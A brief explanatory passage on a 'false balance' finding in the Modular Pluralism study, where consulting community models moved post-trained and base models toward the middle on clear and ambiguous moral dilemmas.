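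False balance appeared in *Modular Pluralism*'s test on moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas had an obvious answer and a target of 100–0, while others were ambiguous and had a target of 50–50. Post-trained models did well on the obvious cases and badly on the ambiguous ones, and base models did the reverse. Consulting the community models moved both towards the middle. The average distance from the targets fell by 16 per cent, but for a post-trained model this shift means less confidence in answers it already had right. A system could avoid this by consulting the community models only on open questions, but someone would have to decide which questions are open.
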